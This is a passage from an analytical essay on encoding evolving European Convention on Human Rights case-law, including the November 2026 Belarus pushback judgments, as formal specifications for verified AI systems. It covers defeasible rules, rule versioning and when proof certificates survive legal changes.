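The people who drafted the Convention had much the same choice. Yildiz (2023), in *From Compromise to Absolutism?*, describes how Seymour Cocks, a British delegate, proposed a list of acts to ban in September 1949: mutilation, sterilisation, torture, beating, drugging people without their consent, and imprisonment with so much light, darkness, noise or silence that it causes mental suffering. Pierre-Henri Teitgen of France answered that it was dangerous to say more, because a list would limit the Convention's effect. Cocks withdrew his list and asked the assembly only to record its abhorrence of mutilation, sterilisation and beating.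 This also failed, as Denmark, Sweden and Norway objected that their laws permitted sterilisation, and the British delegation objected that the United Kingdom still had corporal punishment. Yildiz credits the open wording that was adopted with allowing every state to sign and later judges to adapt it as society changed.

Cocks's list is much closer to what a verifier needs, since a medical record or camera footage could settle whether most of its terms apply. Surprisingly, it would also have banned Tyrer's birching 29 years before the Court did, and most of what the police did to Selmouni. Its references to darkness and noise would have ruled out part of the five techniques. But it doesn't cover urinating on a prisoner, executing one, or sending an asylum-seeker towards danger. So a fixed list can ban some treatment before the courts do and still miss other treatment that they later ban.

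The abstract rule needs no edit after *Selmouni* and *Al-Saadoon*, because only the meaning of its key word changes. It fails on *Bayatyan*, where jailing a conscientious objector violated his freedom of religion, whether or not prison degraded him. It also fails on *KlimaSeniorinnen*, because it restricts what the system does to a person, while the new duty concerns what a state fails to do for a whole population. A rule that needed no edit after any of the four cases would have to be something like "comply with the Convention as the Court reads it", a formula whose single predicate contains the entire case-law.

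A verifier can do little with a predicate that nobody has defined. If the proof has to hold whatever "degrading" means, then any action could count as degrading under some meaning, and the only system that passes is one that never does anything to anyone. The alternative is to treat the predicate as an input, where somebody labels each proposed action and the verifier proves that the system never carries out one labeled "degrading". This protects against a system that ignores its instructions. But, like the certificate in the asylum example, the proof holds whatever people enter, so the labels now determine how "degrading" is read.

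When the Court changes its reading, the engineers leave the abstract formula alone, but the people who supply the labels have to learn the new reading. If a neural network supplies the labels, someone has to retrain it. Retraining people or a network may take more work than editing a definition, and the result is harder to check. Anyone can compare two versions of a definition, but it is difficult to tell whether forty caseworkers have all learned the new reading.

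The two approaches can be combined. The European Commission of Human Rights came close to this in 1969, in a case four countries brought against the Greek military government. It defined torture in general terms, as an aggravated form of inhuman treatment with a purpose such as obtaining a confession. It also named acts that qualified, including severe beatings, beating the soles of the feet, mock executions, and withholding food and water. An engineer could likewise keep the abstract rule and add two lists under it, one of actions that are always forbidden and one of actions a lawyer has cleared. The system sends everything else to a person. A verifier can prove that the system never takes a forbidden action and takes only cleared actions on its own. Applying a new reading usually means moving an item from one list to another.

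A short list of cleared actions keeps the system safe but makes it nearly useless, because so many cases end up with a person. A longer list leaves fewer cases to a person, but a court may later object to any action added to it. In the conscription office, a lawyer in 2010 would have cleared the referral of Jehovah's Witnesses to the prosecutor without hesitation, and the system would have kept referring them after July 2011 until somebody removed that action from the list.

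## Whether readings only widen

Most of the new readings described so far, including those in *Goodwin* and *Bayatyan*, gave people more protection. An engineer who knew only these cases might fix today's reading of each right as a minimum that later editors could add to but never reduce.

Let $\varphi_0$ be today's specification and $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_n$ the requirements that later judgments add. The specification then becomes

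$$\varphi_n = \varphi_0 \land \psi_1 \land \dots \land \psi_n$$

Any system that satisfies $\varphi_n$ also satisfies every earlier version. If the system already meets a new requirement, the engineers keep their old proof and need only prove the addition. Nobody can quietly loosen the rules. The design also resembles the Convention, which sets a minimum, since Article 53 leaves states free to give people more protection.

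Adding a line to a formula doesn't always add protection, though. When the Swiss climate judgment let some associations complain as well as victims, it widened access to the Court but weakened the formula for screening complaints. If the engineer adds the new line but keeps the victims-only one, the formula still shuts the associations out. The engineer can fix this by writing the minimum as a list of who *must* be let in, because that list can grow.

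The design depends on two claims. The first is that readings only widen, so the minimum never demands more than the law does. The second is that more protection is never wrong, so if a court narrowed a right, leaving the specification unchanged would do no harm. Either claim, if true, might be enough to defend the design.

### The judgments of 24 November 2026

In mid-2021 Belarus's ruler, Alexander Lukashenko, announced that the country would no longer stop refugees from travelling west. taz's *Urteil zu Pushbacks* describes this as revenge for EU economic sanctions. Belarus issued tourist visas to people who would never otherwise have gone there, and its security forces took them to the border. Poland, Latvia and Lithuania sent them back. Belarus then refused to readmit them, so some camped for weeks in the strip between the borders.

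The Grand Chamber decided three cases about these returns on the same day.

| Case | Applicants | Did the returns violate Article 3? |
|---|---|---|
| A.R. and Others v. Poland | 32 Afghans | Yes for one man, unanimously |
| H.M.M. and Others v. Latvia | 19 Iraqis of Kurdish origin | Yes for five children and the relatives with them, no for the other adults, both unanimously |
| C.O.C.G. and Others v. Lithuania | Four Cubans | No, by 11 votes to six |

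The Afghans had fled after the Taliban took power. AIDA's *Access to the territory and push backs*, an entry in a database on European asylum systems, reports that they were stuck at the Polish border from August 2021 without food, water, medical help or shelter. On 20 October Poland returned the first applicant to Belarus, although the Court had ordered an interim measure in his favour. He won the case because of that order, and his claim about conditions in the camp would not have been enough on its own. OKO.press' *Uchodźcy w Usnarzu. ETPCz* reports that the judges considered the rest of the group to have been outside Polish territory.

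In the Latvian case, the judges held that the children were evidently vulnerable and needed their families with them, so the protection also covered their parents and an adult sibling. The judges also found that Latvia had left several migrants in degrading conditions. ABC Color's *TEDH* (2026) mentions cold, rain, too little shelter and limited access to food and health care.

In the spring of 2022 Lithuanian border guards returned the Cubans to Belarus six times in ten days, and the Cubans said they had asked for asylum each time. The Court did not decide whether they had, because it thought even six requests would not have shown that these particular people were at risk. *Litwa mówi o historycznym osiągnięciu. Jest wyrok EPTC ws. kryzysu* (2026), an article in the Vilnius Polish-language newspaper Kurier Wileński, reports that the judges noted that the guards had established each applicant's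 identity and country of origin. Lithuania still had to pay each of them €15,000, because it had later detained them under a policy of automatically locking migrants up for six months.

Heri (2026), in *On Instrumentalizing Migration*, points out that Lithuania granted the same four people refugee status in 2023. So the government eventually concluded that they needed protection, after returning them six times without finding out whether they did. The six dissenting judges stressed that the Court had to assess what Lithuania did, not what Belarus did. The vote on the Latvian adults was unanimous, so the dissenters had probably not rejected the new test altogether.

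### Two groups of people to detect

Under the 2019 reading in *Ilias and Ahmed*, a state had to assess whether the other country offered an adequate asylum procedure. The Grand Chamber has now held that this question "lacks pertinence" when the other country is instrumentalising migration. It defined instrumentalisation as encouraging, facilitating or forcing the movement of foreigners to a state's border to destabilise that state or the region. The movement must also be liable to put essential functions of the state at risk, such as law and order, national security, or the state's ability to meet its Convention obligations.

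Border authorities in that situation still have to detect two groups:

- people who are evidently vulnerable, for instance because of age, illness or disability;
- people who have specific grounds for saying that, once returned, they would clearly be in real and immediate danger of death or ill-treatment.

Someone who claims a specific risk has to produce the initial evidence one can reasonably expect in the circumstances. General reports about a country may support the claim but can't establish it alone. Officials must consider valid reasons for missing evidence, such as being stranded between Poland and Belarus, an example from taz.

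In ECHR's *A.R. and Others v. Poland, H.M.M. and Others v. Latvia* (2026), the Court's press service summarized the cases as safeguarding essential rights while reiterating the "limits of Convention protections". More than 30 similar cases were still pending, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP 2* (2026), so the Court will soon apply the new test to many more.

### The return rule with an exception

The old return rule needs an extra condition, and a second rule has to cover the cases which that condition removes:

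$$\begin{aligned}&\mathrm{Returned}(x,c,t) \land \mathrm{Seeker}(x,t) \land \mathrm{Third}(x,c) \land \neg\mathrm{Examined}(x,t) \land \neg\mathrm{Instr}(c,t)\\ &\quad\Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Assessed}(c,t) \land \mathrm{Access}(x,c,t) \land \mathrm{Adequate}(c,t)\\[6pt]&\mathrm{Returned}(x,c,t) \land \mathrm{Third}(x,c) \land \neg\mathrm{Examined}(x,t) \land \mathrm{Instr}(c,t)\\ &\quad\Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Screened}(x,t) \land \big((\mathrm{Vulnerable}(x,t) \lor \mathrm{Specific}(x,c,t)) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Needs}(x,c,t)\big)\end{aligned}$$

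| New predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Instr | At time $t$, country $c$ is instrumentalising migration against the state |
| Screened | The state has used an effective procedure to detect both groups |
| Vulnerable | $x$ is evidently vulnerable |
| Specific | $x$ has a specific basis for claiming an evident, real and immediate risk in $c$ |
| Needs | The state has assessed whether $x$ needs protection before the return |

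The word "needs" in the formula follows ABC Color, which describes a duty to assess these people's needs before returning them. According to taz, states may not send them back at all, but ABC Color's account fits better with what the Court found against Poland.

Only the first rule uses the word "seeker". Under the second, a child or a visibly ill man belongs to a protected group whether or not he asks for asylum, and the Cubans' case shows that asking is not enough for anyone else. So the new reading isn't simply a weaker version of the old one. A system could obey the 2019 rule and still violate the second by returning a disabled man who never asked for asylum, so its old certificate would not cover his case.

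Two cases prove that a careful engineer in 2019 could not have written the exception with the symbols already there. The first is one of the returns to Belarus in *M.K. and Others v. Poland* (2020), where the Court applied the *Ilias and Ahmed* safeguard and found a violation of Article 3. The second is the return to Belarus in 2022 of a healthy adult who asked for asylum but had no specific evidence of risk. In both cases, Returned, Seeker and Third are true and Examined is false, and we assume that Assessed, Access and Adequate are false too. Since all seven old symbols have the same values, any formula built from them gives the same verdict on both returns, but the Court's verdicts differ.

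The difference is Belarus's reason for letting people travel to the border, and nothing in the old signature describes another government's motives. An engineer could get the right answers with a rule that names Belarus and a range of dates, but that rule would give wrong answers once another country tried the same tactic. There was also little precedent to copy. Verfassungsblog's *From the EU-Belarus Border to Strasbourg* notes that the hearing in February 2025 was the first time anyone had asked the Court to interpret the Convention in this context.

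The new symbol is also hard to assign a value, because somebody has to decide whether a foreign government intends to destabilise the state and whether the danger to essential functions is serious enough. European Law Blog objects that the Court did not explain who decides this, on what evidence, or when the situation ends. In the invented asylum office, the woman from country K would have her claim examined if an official marked K's asylum procedure as inadequate. If a ministry then entered "true" for Instr, the same system could propose her return unless she was evidently vulnerable or had specific evidence. That one entry would change the outcome for everyone arriving from K, and the verifier would accept it.

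Even the interim measure is harder to encode than it looked, because an encoder has to record when the border guards learned of it as well as when the Court issued it. The Court had ordered one in the Cubans' case too, but the border authorities did not hear of it immediately. The judges accepted the government's explanation and found, again by 11 votes to six, that Lithuania had not obstructed the applicants' right to complain to the Court.

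### New facts or a narrower right?

The Court maintains that Article 3 has not changed. The judges repeated that it is absolute even in the most difficult circumstances and that nobody may be subjected to treatment above its threshold of severity. They wrote that the Court had dealt with sudden mass arrivals before, but that Belarus had orchestrated these for its own political goals. In their view, Belarus was trying to "exploit the Convention" against its purpose, and the Convention would become less effective if outside governments could use its obligations to weaken the states bound by them. The Court's president, Mattias Guyomar, spoke of a "new reality".

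In tv3.lt's *Lietuvos ministrai sveikina EŽTT sprendimą dėl migrantų*, Lithuania's justice minister, Rita Tamašunienė, calls the judgment a historic achievement, and the interior minister, Martynas Katelynas, says that Lithuania will go on using its right to turn people back. The justice ministry said that the Court had formulated a special legal standard for states in this situation, so the government's side doesn't describe the outcome as an old rule applied to new facts.

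Critics agree that the standard is new and think it unlawful in substance. Article 15 of the Convention lets a state *derogate* from (suspend) some rights, but never Article 3, in war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The state must notify the Council of Europe and do only what is strictly necessary. European Law Blog argues that the judgments amount to a de facto derogation from Article 3 without any of these safeguards, because the threat to the state now determines how closely it must examine the risk to the person. The critique also calls the reasoning circular, because the definition of instrumentalisation includes a state's difficulty in meeting its Convention obligations, which then becomes a reason to ask less of the state.

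Amnesty International called the judgments a devastating blow, as ERR's *Euroopa Inimõiguste Kohus andis loa migrante Valgevenesse tagasi saata* reports. Its head of strategic litigation, Mandi Mudarikwa, said they limit an absolute protection to people who can show evident vulnerability or immediate danger. Before the judgments, FRA, the EU's rights agency, held that states can't limit the ban on returning people to serious harm, even in wartime.

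"Derogation" is a little too strong, because returning someone to torture still violates Article 3, and the Court found violations in two of the three cases. But the critics are right that the change is more than a response to new facts. Belarus's motives explain why a person arrived at the border, but they don't show whether Belarus or the person's home country is dangerous. Someone in the same danger as the applicants in *M.K.* can now lose the check that would have revealed that danger. This is a narrowing as defined here, because the right-holder has less protection than before. An encoder would find that conclusion hard to avoid, because the return rule consists almost entirely of checks.

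### What the governments asked for

The judgments came after governments had spent 18 months openly asking for a different reading of the Convention. In May 2025 nine states, led by Italy and Denmark, published a letter calling for "a new and open-minded conversation" about how to interpret it. David Blundell, a British barrister, writes in Solicitors Journal that their proposals all pointed towards a more restrictive approach to migration cases. The Council of Europe's Secretary General responded to the letter within days, stressing the judges' independence.

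On 10 December 2025 all 46 member states agreed to draft a political declaration. The same day, 27 of them signed a stricter statement of their own. It listed five challenges, including the instrumentalisation of migration and the need for clarity about when treatment becomes inhuman or degrading.

The 46 foreign ministers adopted the Chişinău Declaration by consensus on 15 May 2026. The day before, the British Foreign Secretary, Yvette Cooper, had announced "an updated interpretation of Articles 3 and 8", but the text was milder. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Council of Europe* reports that the ministers reaffirmed the Court as the authoritative interpreter of the Convention and asked it for guidance.

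The Declaration is not legally binding. Blundell adds that it doesn't count as material for interpretation under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, partly because the Court had no role in drafting it. That reason is weak, since Article 31 concerns agreement among the parties to a treaty and doesn't require a court to take part. A stronger reason is that the ministers called their text political and left interpretation to the judges. Jha (2026), in *Soft Words, Hard Borders*, agrees that the Declaration doesn't change the law, but thinks governments spent months on it to influence how lawyers and judges would later talk about refugee protection.

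The ministers also asked the Court to give "appropriate consideration to present-day conditions". They had used the same words in Copenhagen in 2018, and the idea comes from *Tyrer*. Blundell finds this an unusual use of the living instrument doctrine, which lawyers normally invoke to support more generous readings. But if judges have to read the Convention in the light of present-day conditions, and those now include a neighbouring state that sends people to the border as a weapon, they can cite the doctrine for a narrower reading as easily as for a wider one.

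None of this shows that the governments' campaign caused the judgments. Heri thinks the Court clearly meant to accommodate the states' concerns, though she notes that its definition of instrumentalisation is slightly narrower than the ministers'. The three governments had already made their arguments at the hearing in February 2025, three months before the letter of the nine. The Court had moved in the states' favour even before that hearing. *Awaiting the European Court of Human Rights' Judgment on Pushbacks* (Kamiński, 2026) traces two earlier migration cases, against Italy and Spain, in which the Grand Chamber reached different conclusions from the Chamber that first heard them. In the Spanish case, the Grand Chamber accepted in 2020 that Spain could turn back people who had climbed the border fence of one of its North African enclaves.

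### Is this one exception or a trend?

If a reading has narrowed even once, the claim that readings only widen is false. How often readings narrow still matters, because an engineer might tolerate a design that fails once in fifty years.

Retreats are hard to count because the Court seldom announces one. It tends to say so when it widens a right, as in *Goodwin*, but it usually narrows one by distinguishing the earlier case, as it did in November 2026. In *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe?* (2020), Laurence Helfer and Erik Voeten looked for indirect evidence in the separate opinions that judges attached to Grand Chamber judgments between 1998 and 2018. They picked out those in which a judge accused the majority of tacitly overturning earlier case-law in the government's favour, and found that such accusations became significantly more common in the second half of the period.

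Alec Stone Sweet, Wayne Sandholtz and Mads Andenas disputed the inference in a reply in the same journal. They argued that a dissenting judge has lost the argument and has good reason to describe the result as a break with precedent, so one has to examine what the majority decided. The objection is fair, because more accusations could mean more retreats or just a more divided or outspoken bench. But these judges know the case-law well and heard the arguments, so their complaints are at least weak evidence that something changed.

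Ita and Hicks's *Beyond Expansion or Restriction* avoids the problem of dissents by using a different sort of count. It examines the Court's cases from January 1979 to December 2016 in which a government argued that the complaint fell outside the Convention. When the Court applied both the living instrument doctrine and the margin of appreciation at this stage, it sometimes widened the Convention's scope and sometimes narrowed it. Ita and Hicks also found that bringing a subject within the Convention is different from finding a violation, and that the Court remained reluctant to give states new duties. The study covers only one kind of dispute, but it does not support the idea that readings only widen.

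So an engineer should expect readings to narrow occasionally, and less visibly than they widen. Someone who updates a specification only when the Court declares a change would probably catch most of the additions but miss many of the exceptions.

### Princess Caroline and the press

The design might still be defensible if extra protection never did any harm. In the return example, it seems to do none. If an engineer kept the 2019 rule, ignored the exception and added only the duty to detect vulnerable people, the system would send the Cubans' files for a full examination. Lithuania has no Convention duty to return anybody, so examining the claims would violate nobody's rights. The government would lose a power that the Court says it has, but it could not complain about that if it had chosen this specification.

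Other rights fit this pattern of widening less well. Caroline von Hannover, the eldest daughter of Prince Rainier of Monaco, spent much of the 1990s trying to stop German magazines from printing photographs of her private life, including ones of her shopping, riding, skiing, and tripping at a beach club. In December 1999 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court sided with her on the pictures that showed her with her children but allowed most of the others. It reasoned that a public figure like her had to accept photographs in public places unless she had withdrawn somewhere secluded, and that press freedom covers entertainment too.

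In *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004), a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously held that German courts had violated Princess Caroline of Monaco's right to private life by allowing magazines to publish photographs of her daily life. The judges found that the pictures did not contribute to a debate of general interest, since she held no public office and the magazines were only satisfying curiosity. The ruling expanded her privacy by restricting the magazines' freedom to publish.

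Suppose a photo agency uses an AI system to decide which pictures to take down after a complaint. In 1999 its engineers fix press freedom as a minimum, in the form that the German court had given it. For a picture $p$ of a public figure:

$$\mathrm{PublicPlace}(p) \land \neg\mathrm{Secluded}(p) \Rightarrow \neg\mathrm{Removed}(p)$$

In 2004 they add the new protection for privacy:

$$\mathrm{PrivateLife}(p) \land \neg\mathrm{Debate}(p) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Removed}(p)$$

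Then somebody complains about a picture of the princess buying vegetables at a market. She is in a public place and not secluded, so the system must leave the picture up. But the picture shows her private life and adds nothing to any debate, so the system must also take it down. It can't do both, so the engineers have to weaken one of the two rules, but the design doesn't allow them to weaken any.

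The two lines come from different courts, but the European Court can produce the same conflict by itself, because it interprets both Article 8, on private life, and Article 10, on freedom of expression. The Grand Chamber decided two German cases on 7 February 2012. In *Axel Springer AG v. Germany* it held that German courts had violated a publisher's freedom of expression by restricting its reports on a television actor's arrest for possessing cocaine. In *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* it found no violation of the princess's privacy in a photograph of her on a skiing holiday, printed in a magazine with an article about her father's illness. An engineer who had read the 2004 judgment as barring magazines from printing her holiday pictures, and had fixed that as a minimum, would now be blocking a picture that the Court considered publishable.

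An additions-only specification is therefore safest for prohibitions on conduct that nobody else has a right to. Nobody has a right to have the state birch a teenager, so a ban on birching can stay in place permanently without conflicting with a later judgment. Many Article 3 duties are like this, but under Articles 8 to 11, which cover private life, religion, expression and association, one person's claim regularly conflicts with another's.

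It isn't always obvious which kind of right is involved. The Grand Chamber partly disagreed with the view that examining an asylum claim harms nobody's rights, which had made the return rule look safe. It counted the state's ability to meet its Convention obligations among the things that instrumentalised migration puts at risk, and the state owes those obligations to other people. Examining one claim hardly threatens that ability, but a government could argue that ten thousand claims arriving in a month would. A rule applied to one person at a time can't represent that argument.

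## Updating the rules: dates, exceptions and new proofs

Because readings of a right can narrow as well as widen, engineers need an orderly way to weaken rules as well as add them. If they overwrite the old formula, nobody can tell afterwards what the system had to do before the change. A small edit to a long formula can also easily change cases the engineer did not consider.

### Exceptions that leave the old rule alone

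Lawmakers usually state an exception separately rather than rewriting the general rule, and lawyers understand that the exception takes priority. *Defeasible logic* handles exceptions the same way. Governatori and Rotolo's *Changing Legal Systems*, a two-part paper from 2008, uses it to model changes in the law, partly because a computer can work out the conclusions in time proportional to the size of the rulebook.

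The logic has three kinds of rule. If the conditions of a *strict rule* hold, its conclusion always holds. If the conditions of a *defeasible rule* hold, its conclusion normally holds, but a conflicting rule can defeat it. A *defeater* can only block the conclusion of another rule. A separate list ranks rules that conflict.

To prove a conclusion, the program looks for a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. It then checks that every rule for the opposite conclusion either has a condition that fails or ranks below a rule supporting the first conclusion. If two rules conflict and neither ranks higher, the program draws no conclusion. For example, in January 2007 South East Queensland banned people from watering their gardens, except on three days a week for odd-numbered houses and three others for even-numbered ones. Governatori and Rotolo encode this as one ban, two permissions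 and a ranking that changes with the day of the week.

In the return rule, let Unexamined stand for the original four conditions (the state returns an asylum-seeker to a third country without examining the claim), and Duty for the duty to assess that country's asylum procedure. With $\Rightarrow$ for a defeasible rule and $\leadsto$ for a defeater, the rule of 2019 and the exception of November 2026 become:

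$$\begin{aligned}r_1&:\ \mathrm{Unexamined}(x,c,t) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Duty}(c,t)\\ r_2&:\ \mathrm{Unexamined}(x,c,t),\ \mathrm{Instr}(c,t) \leadsto \neg\mathrm{Duty}(c,t)\end{aligned}$$

The first line stays as it was in 2019, and the second shows what happened to the duty. A defeater suits the judgments quite well because they only lift the duty, and a state may still assess the asylum procedure if it wants to. The default is also the safer one, because if nobody has entered a value for Instr, the exception does not apply and the duty remains.

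If the Court later withdrew the exception, an engineer would delete $r_2$ and the duty would return. In ordinary logic, deleting a premise never produces a new conclusion, but here it can. So an editor can't assume that more rules mean more duties, and should recompute the conclusions after every change.

The proposal for guaranteed safe AI by Dalrymple and colleagues allows ranked rules, and gives the example of a self-driving car whose specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority. But many verifiers accept only an ordinary formula, so somebody has to translate the rulebook into one. After ten years of exceptions to exceptions, a lawyer may find the translation hard to follow.

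### Repeal from now on, or from the start

When an authority removes a rule, lawyers ask when the removal takes effect. *Abrogation* usually removes the rule only for the future, so its past effects stand. *Annulment* removes the rule and all its effects, as if it had never been valid.

Suppose a law of 2006 classes anyone who earns less than 5,000 euros a year as needy, and another law gives needy people a free council house. In 2007 a new law lowers the limit to 3,000 euros, and another grants needy people medical aid. If the authority annuls the 2006 definition, a woman who earns 4,000 euros never had a right to the house. Governatori and Rotolo explain that if the authority abrogates the definition, jurists may argue that she keeps the house but can't claim the medical aid. A program therefore has to treat her as needy for the house but not for the medical aid.

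The formal study of such changes goes back to Alchourrón and Makinson's *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (1981). Their work on removing norms from a legal code led to a general theory of how to give up a belief while changing as little else as possible. Its basic operation is *contraction*, which removes a conclusion from the set of claims one accepts. Contraction looks like a natural model of repeal, and Governatori and Rotolo tested whether it can also represent annulment.

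Given the fact $A$ and the rules $A \Rightarrow B$ and $B \Rightarrow C$, annulling the first rule should remove both $B$ and $C$, because $C$ depended on $B$. Contracting $B$ removes only $B$ and leaves $C$ without support. Removing everything that follows from $B$ would remove $C$ too, but it would do so even if the code also contained the rule $A \Rightarrow C$, which justifies $C$ without $B$.

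The method fails more badly on a tax example. The code has one rule, that people with high incomes pay the top rate, and one taxpayer, Nino, who has a high income. Contracting "high income" leaves a code under which everybody pays the top rate, whatever they earn. The method fails because it rebuilds the rules from a list of conclusions that doesn't record which rule produced each one.

Governatori and Rotolo therefore abandoned contraction and added time to the logic. But the case against the older theory is weaker than they first thought. In *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, Rotolo (2010) later accepted that, under some restrictions, revising the rules themselves rather than their conclusions can capture significant aspects of annulment.

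A new reading by the European Court partly resembles both an annulment and an abrogation. For Mr Bayatyan, the 2011 judgment worked like an annulment, because it applied to a prison term that was long over. For objectors whose complaints the Court had already rejected, it worked more like an abrogation, because it did not reopen their cases. A judgment also does not delete anything from national law. Maranhão (2023) distinguishes a rule's validity (whether it belongs to the legal system) from its efficacy, and notes that official acts can change either. An encoding of Armenian law would have needed to keep the conscription offence as a valid rule after July 2011 while limiting its effect on objectors.

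### Two dates on every rule

Governatori and Rotolo propose giving each rule two dates: the date at which the rule is in force, and the date of the version of the legal system being consulted. They call each version a *repository*, a snapshot of the rules known to exist at that moment. The notation $r(t, t')$ stands for the content of rule $r$ at time $t$, according to the version from time $t'$. A retroactive change adds a new version with a different account of the past and leaves the old versions unchanged.

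In their example, a tax rule in force from 1 January sets a top rate of 50 per cent for anyone whose taxable income exceeds $100,000 by 31 January, to be calculated on 28 February. On 15 February a new law reduces the rate to 30 per cent. An employee who passes the threshold on 4 January owes 50 per cent if she files on 20 January, but 30 per cent if she waits until after 15 February. The rates differ because a different version of the law applies, even though her income and the date for which the rate is calculated are the same.

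The return rule needs both dates because years passed between the conduct and the judgment. Lithuanian guards returned the four Cubans in March and April 2022, and the Court ruled on 24 November 2026, as Kurier Wileński reports.

| Date of the return | Version of the rules | What the return rule required |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | April 2022 | An assessment of whether Belarus gave access to an adequate asylum procedure |
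| April 2022 | December 2026 | An effective procedure to detect evidently vulnerable people and people with specific evidence of risk |

Suppose an auditor in December 2026 runs a program over all the returns of 2022. If the program stores only the date an engineer recorded each rule, it will treat the new reading as starting in November 2026. It will apply the 2019 rule to the Cubans and report a violation of Article 3, although the Grand Chamber found none. If the engineers instead backdate the new rule and delete the old one, the program will reach the same result as the Court, but it can no longer show what the rule required in the spring of 2022. An engineer who correctly built a system to the 2019 reading will then appear to have made a mistake.

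With both dates, the auditor can judge the engineer and the state separately. The auditor should judge the engineer by the April 2022 version, because the engineer could not have known about a judgment four years in the future, and use the December 2026 version to predict how the Court would judge the state.

Sometimes both versions of the rule give the same verdict for different reasons. In October 2021, Poland returned an Afghan man despite an interim measure. Under the 2019 rule, the return was unlawful unless Poland had assessed the asylum procedure in Belarus. European Law Blog's *The Grand Chamber’s Instrumentalisation Judgments* explains that, under the new rule, the measure should have led the authorities to treat him as someone facing a specific risk, and that Poland had no effective procedure for identifying such people.

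The later version can also be stricter. It protects a visibly disabled man who crossed the border in April 2022 without asking for asylum, so a state might be held responsible for not carrying out a check that the return rule did not yet include. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice complained that states can't comply with an obligation nobody has articulated, and his complaint has some merit here. Storing both dates doesn't resolve the complaint, but it lets people find the cases where it applies.

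An engineer also has to decide how far back a new rule goes. This is fairly easy for the exception of November 2026, which has its own condition. Even dating it back to 1953 doesn't affect *M.K. and Others v. Poland*, which the Court decided a year before Belarus began its campaign. The lower threshold for torture in *Selmouni* has no such condition. An engineer who dated it back to 1953 might reclassify the interrogation techniques of 1971, but the Court said only that it could classify such acts differently "in future".

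### When an old proof survives

Once the new rule is in the rulebook, the engineers need to know whether their certificate still holds. Let $B$ be the set of all behaviours that the system can produce in the world model. Let $[\varphi]$ be the set of behaviours that the old specification allows, and $[\varphi']$ the set that the new one allows. Then:

$$\begin{aligned}&B \subseteq [\varphi] &&\text{(the old certificate)}\\ &[\varphi] \subseteq [\varphi'] &&\text{(the old specification implies the new one)}\\ &\text{so } B \subseteq [\varphi'] &&\text{(the system satisfies the new specification)}\end{aligned}$$

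The system does not appear in the second line, so one check is enough for every system with a certificate for $\varphi$. The argument also works for probability bounds. Anything that violates the new specification also violates the old one, so if the probability of violating the old one is at most $\delta$, the probability of violating the new one is too.

If the second line fails, some behaviour satisfies the old specification but violates the new one. The system may never produce such behaviour, but the old certificate doesn't rule it out, so the engineers need another proof. They can keep the old certificate and prove only that $B$ contains no such behaviour.

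The death penalty cases are an example of a widening. Removing the exception for executions makes the rule stricter, so the test fails. The remaining proof must show that the system never contributes to a killing that only this exception would have allowed. For most systems, this proof is probably short.

The November 2026 judgments narrowed the right, so one might expect every old certificate to survive. The first of the two new rules does pass the test. Let $A$ be the four conditions of the 2019 rule, $C$ its three safeguards and $I$ the statement that the country instrumentalises migration. In ordinary logic,

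$$(A \Rightarrow C)\ \text{ implies }\ (A \land \neg I \Rightarrow C)$$

because whenever $A$ and $\neg I$ both hold, $A$ holds, and then so does $C$. This is true whatever value $I$ has. The old certificate therefore covers the first rule even if the world model contains no information about what Belarus is doing.

The second rule, on detecting vulnerable people and people with specific evidence, fails the test because of cases like the disabled man's. The engineers can't state the rule until they add its new predicates to the specification. The office has to record whether it screened each person and what it found. A guarantee that the screening actually finds vulnerable people would need a world model that predicts how well border guards recognise illness in a forest at night. The judgment reduced protection overall, but it replaced one safeguard with another, so it still invalidated the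 certificate for part of the rule.

An engineer who had proved something stronger in 2019 would have had no work to do. Suppose the certificate shows that the system never proposes returning anyone to a third country without an examination of the claim:

$$\neg\big(\mathrm{Returned}(x,c,t) \land \mathrm{Third}(x,c) \land \neg\mathrm{Examined}(x,t)\big)$$

This implies the 2019 rule and both 2026 rules, because it makes their conditions false. Such a certificate lasts longer because the system does less. But the state would have to examine every claim, including those the Court allows it to skip, and a government that bought the system to save time would not want that.

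The test has a serious flaw because it cannot detect a change in what a predicate means. If the Court raises the standard for an adequate asylum procedure, the office may only give its officials new instructions on when to enter "true" for Adequate. The formula stays the same, so it passes the test trivially, although Adequate now means something else. Engineers can reduce this danger by never reusing a name. If they call the predicates $\mathrm{Adequate}_{2019}$ and $\mathrm{Adequate}_{2027}$, the test will fail until somebody states how the two are related, so a person has to look at the change.

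### What a new proof costs

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers have to repeat a suite of tests for each new AI system, but that once good specifications and scalable verifiers exist, formally verifying each further system takes much less work. This argument works best when the specification stays the same. When a court changes its reading of a right and the implication test fails, every certified system needs a new proof at the same time.

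Nobody has measured how much work it takes to re-verify an AI system after a change in the law, because nobody has yet certified one against a legal right. The developers of the seL4 microkernel published comparable figures for ordinary software in 2009. Adding an operation that combined several existing ones took a day to design and build and less than a week to verify. Changing how the kernel handles replies between programs affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but took about one person-year to re-verify, or 17 per cent of the original effort. The second change broke assumptions that the proof relied on in many places.

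This work probably takes less effort now, since machines do much more of the search for proofs, and researchers on *proof repair* build tools that adapt an old proof to a changed definition. The ratio between the two kinds of change still shows that the length of an edit is a poor guide to the effort it requires. A new reading that affects assumptions throughout the proof will take a lot of work even if it adds only one line to the specification.

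A more ambitious idea is to verify continuously. Delgrange imagines a warehouse delivery robot that updates its model of the world as it works. If traffic patterns change and the safety margin shrinks, the verifier rejects risky updates and directs the robot to collect more data. If the robot discovers a shortcut it has rarely used, the verifier marks it as uncertified until the robot has established whether forklifts drive there. One existing technique accepts a new policy only if it is provably at least as good under every model that fits the data, but it needs a lot of data and hasn't scaled to large problems. Delgrange offers a research agenda and doesn't measure the resources continuous verification would need.

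Delgrange's agenda also includes a language model that rewrites the specification itself, for instance when a corridor is blocked. That may be reasonable in a warehouse, where a robot can discover the blockage by driving into the corridor. It would be a bad idea for the return rule, because a system that has difficulty satisfying a safeguard should not be able to redefine it. A system also cannot learn from experience at a border that judges in Strasbourg have changed their reading.

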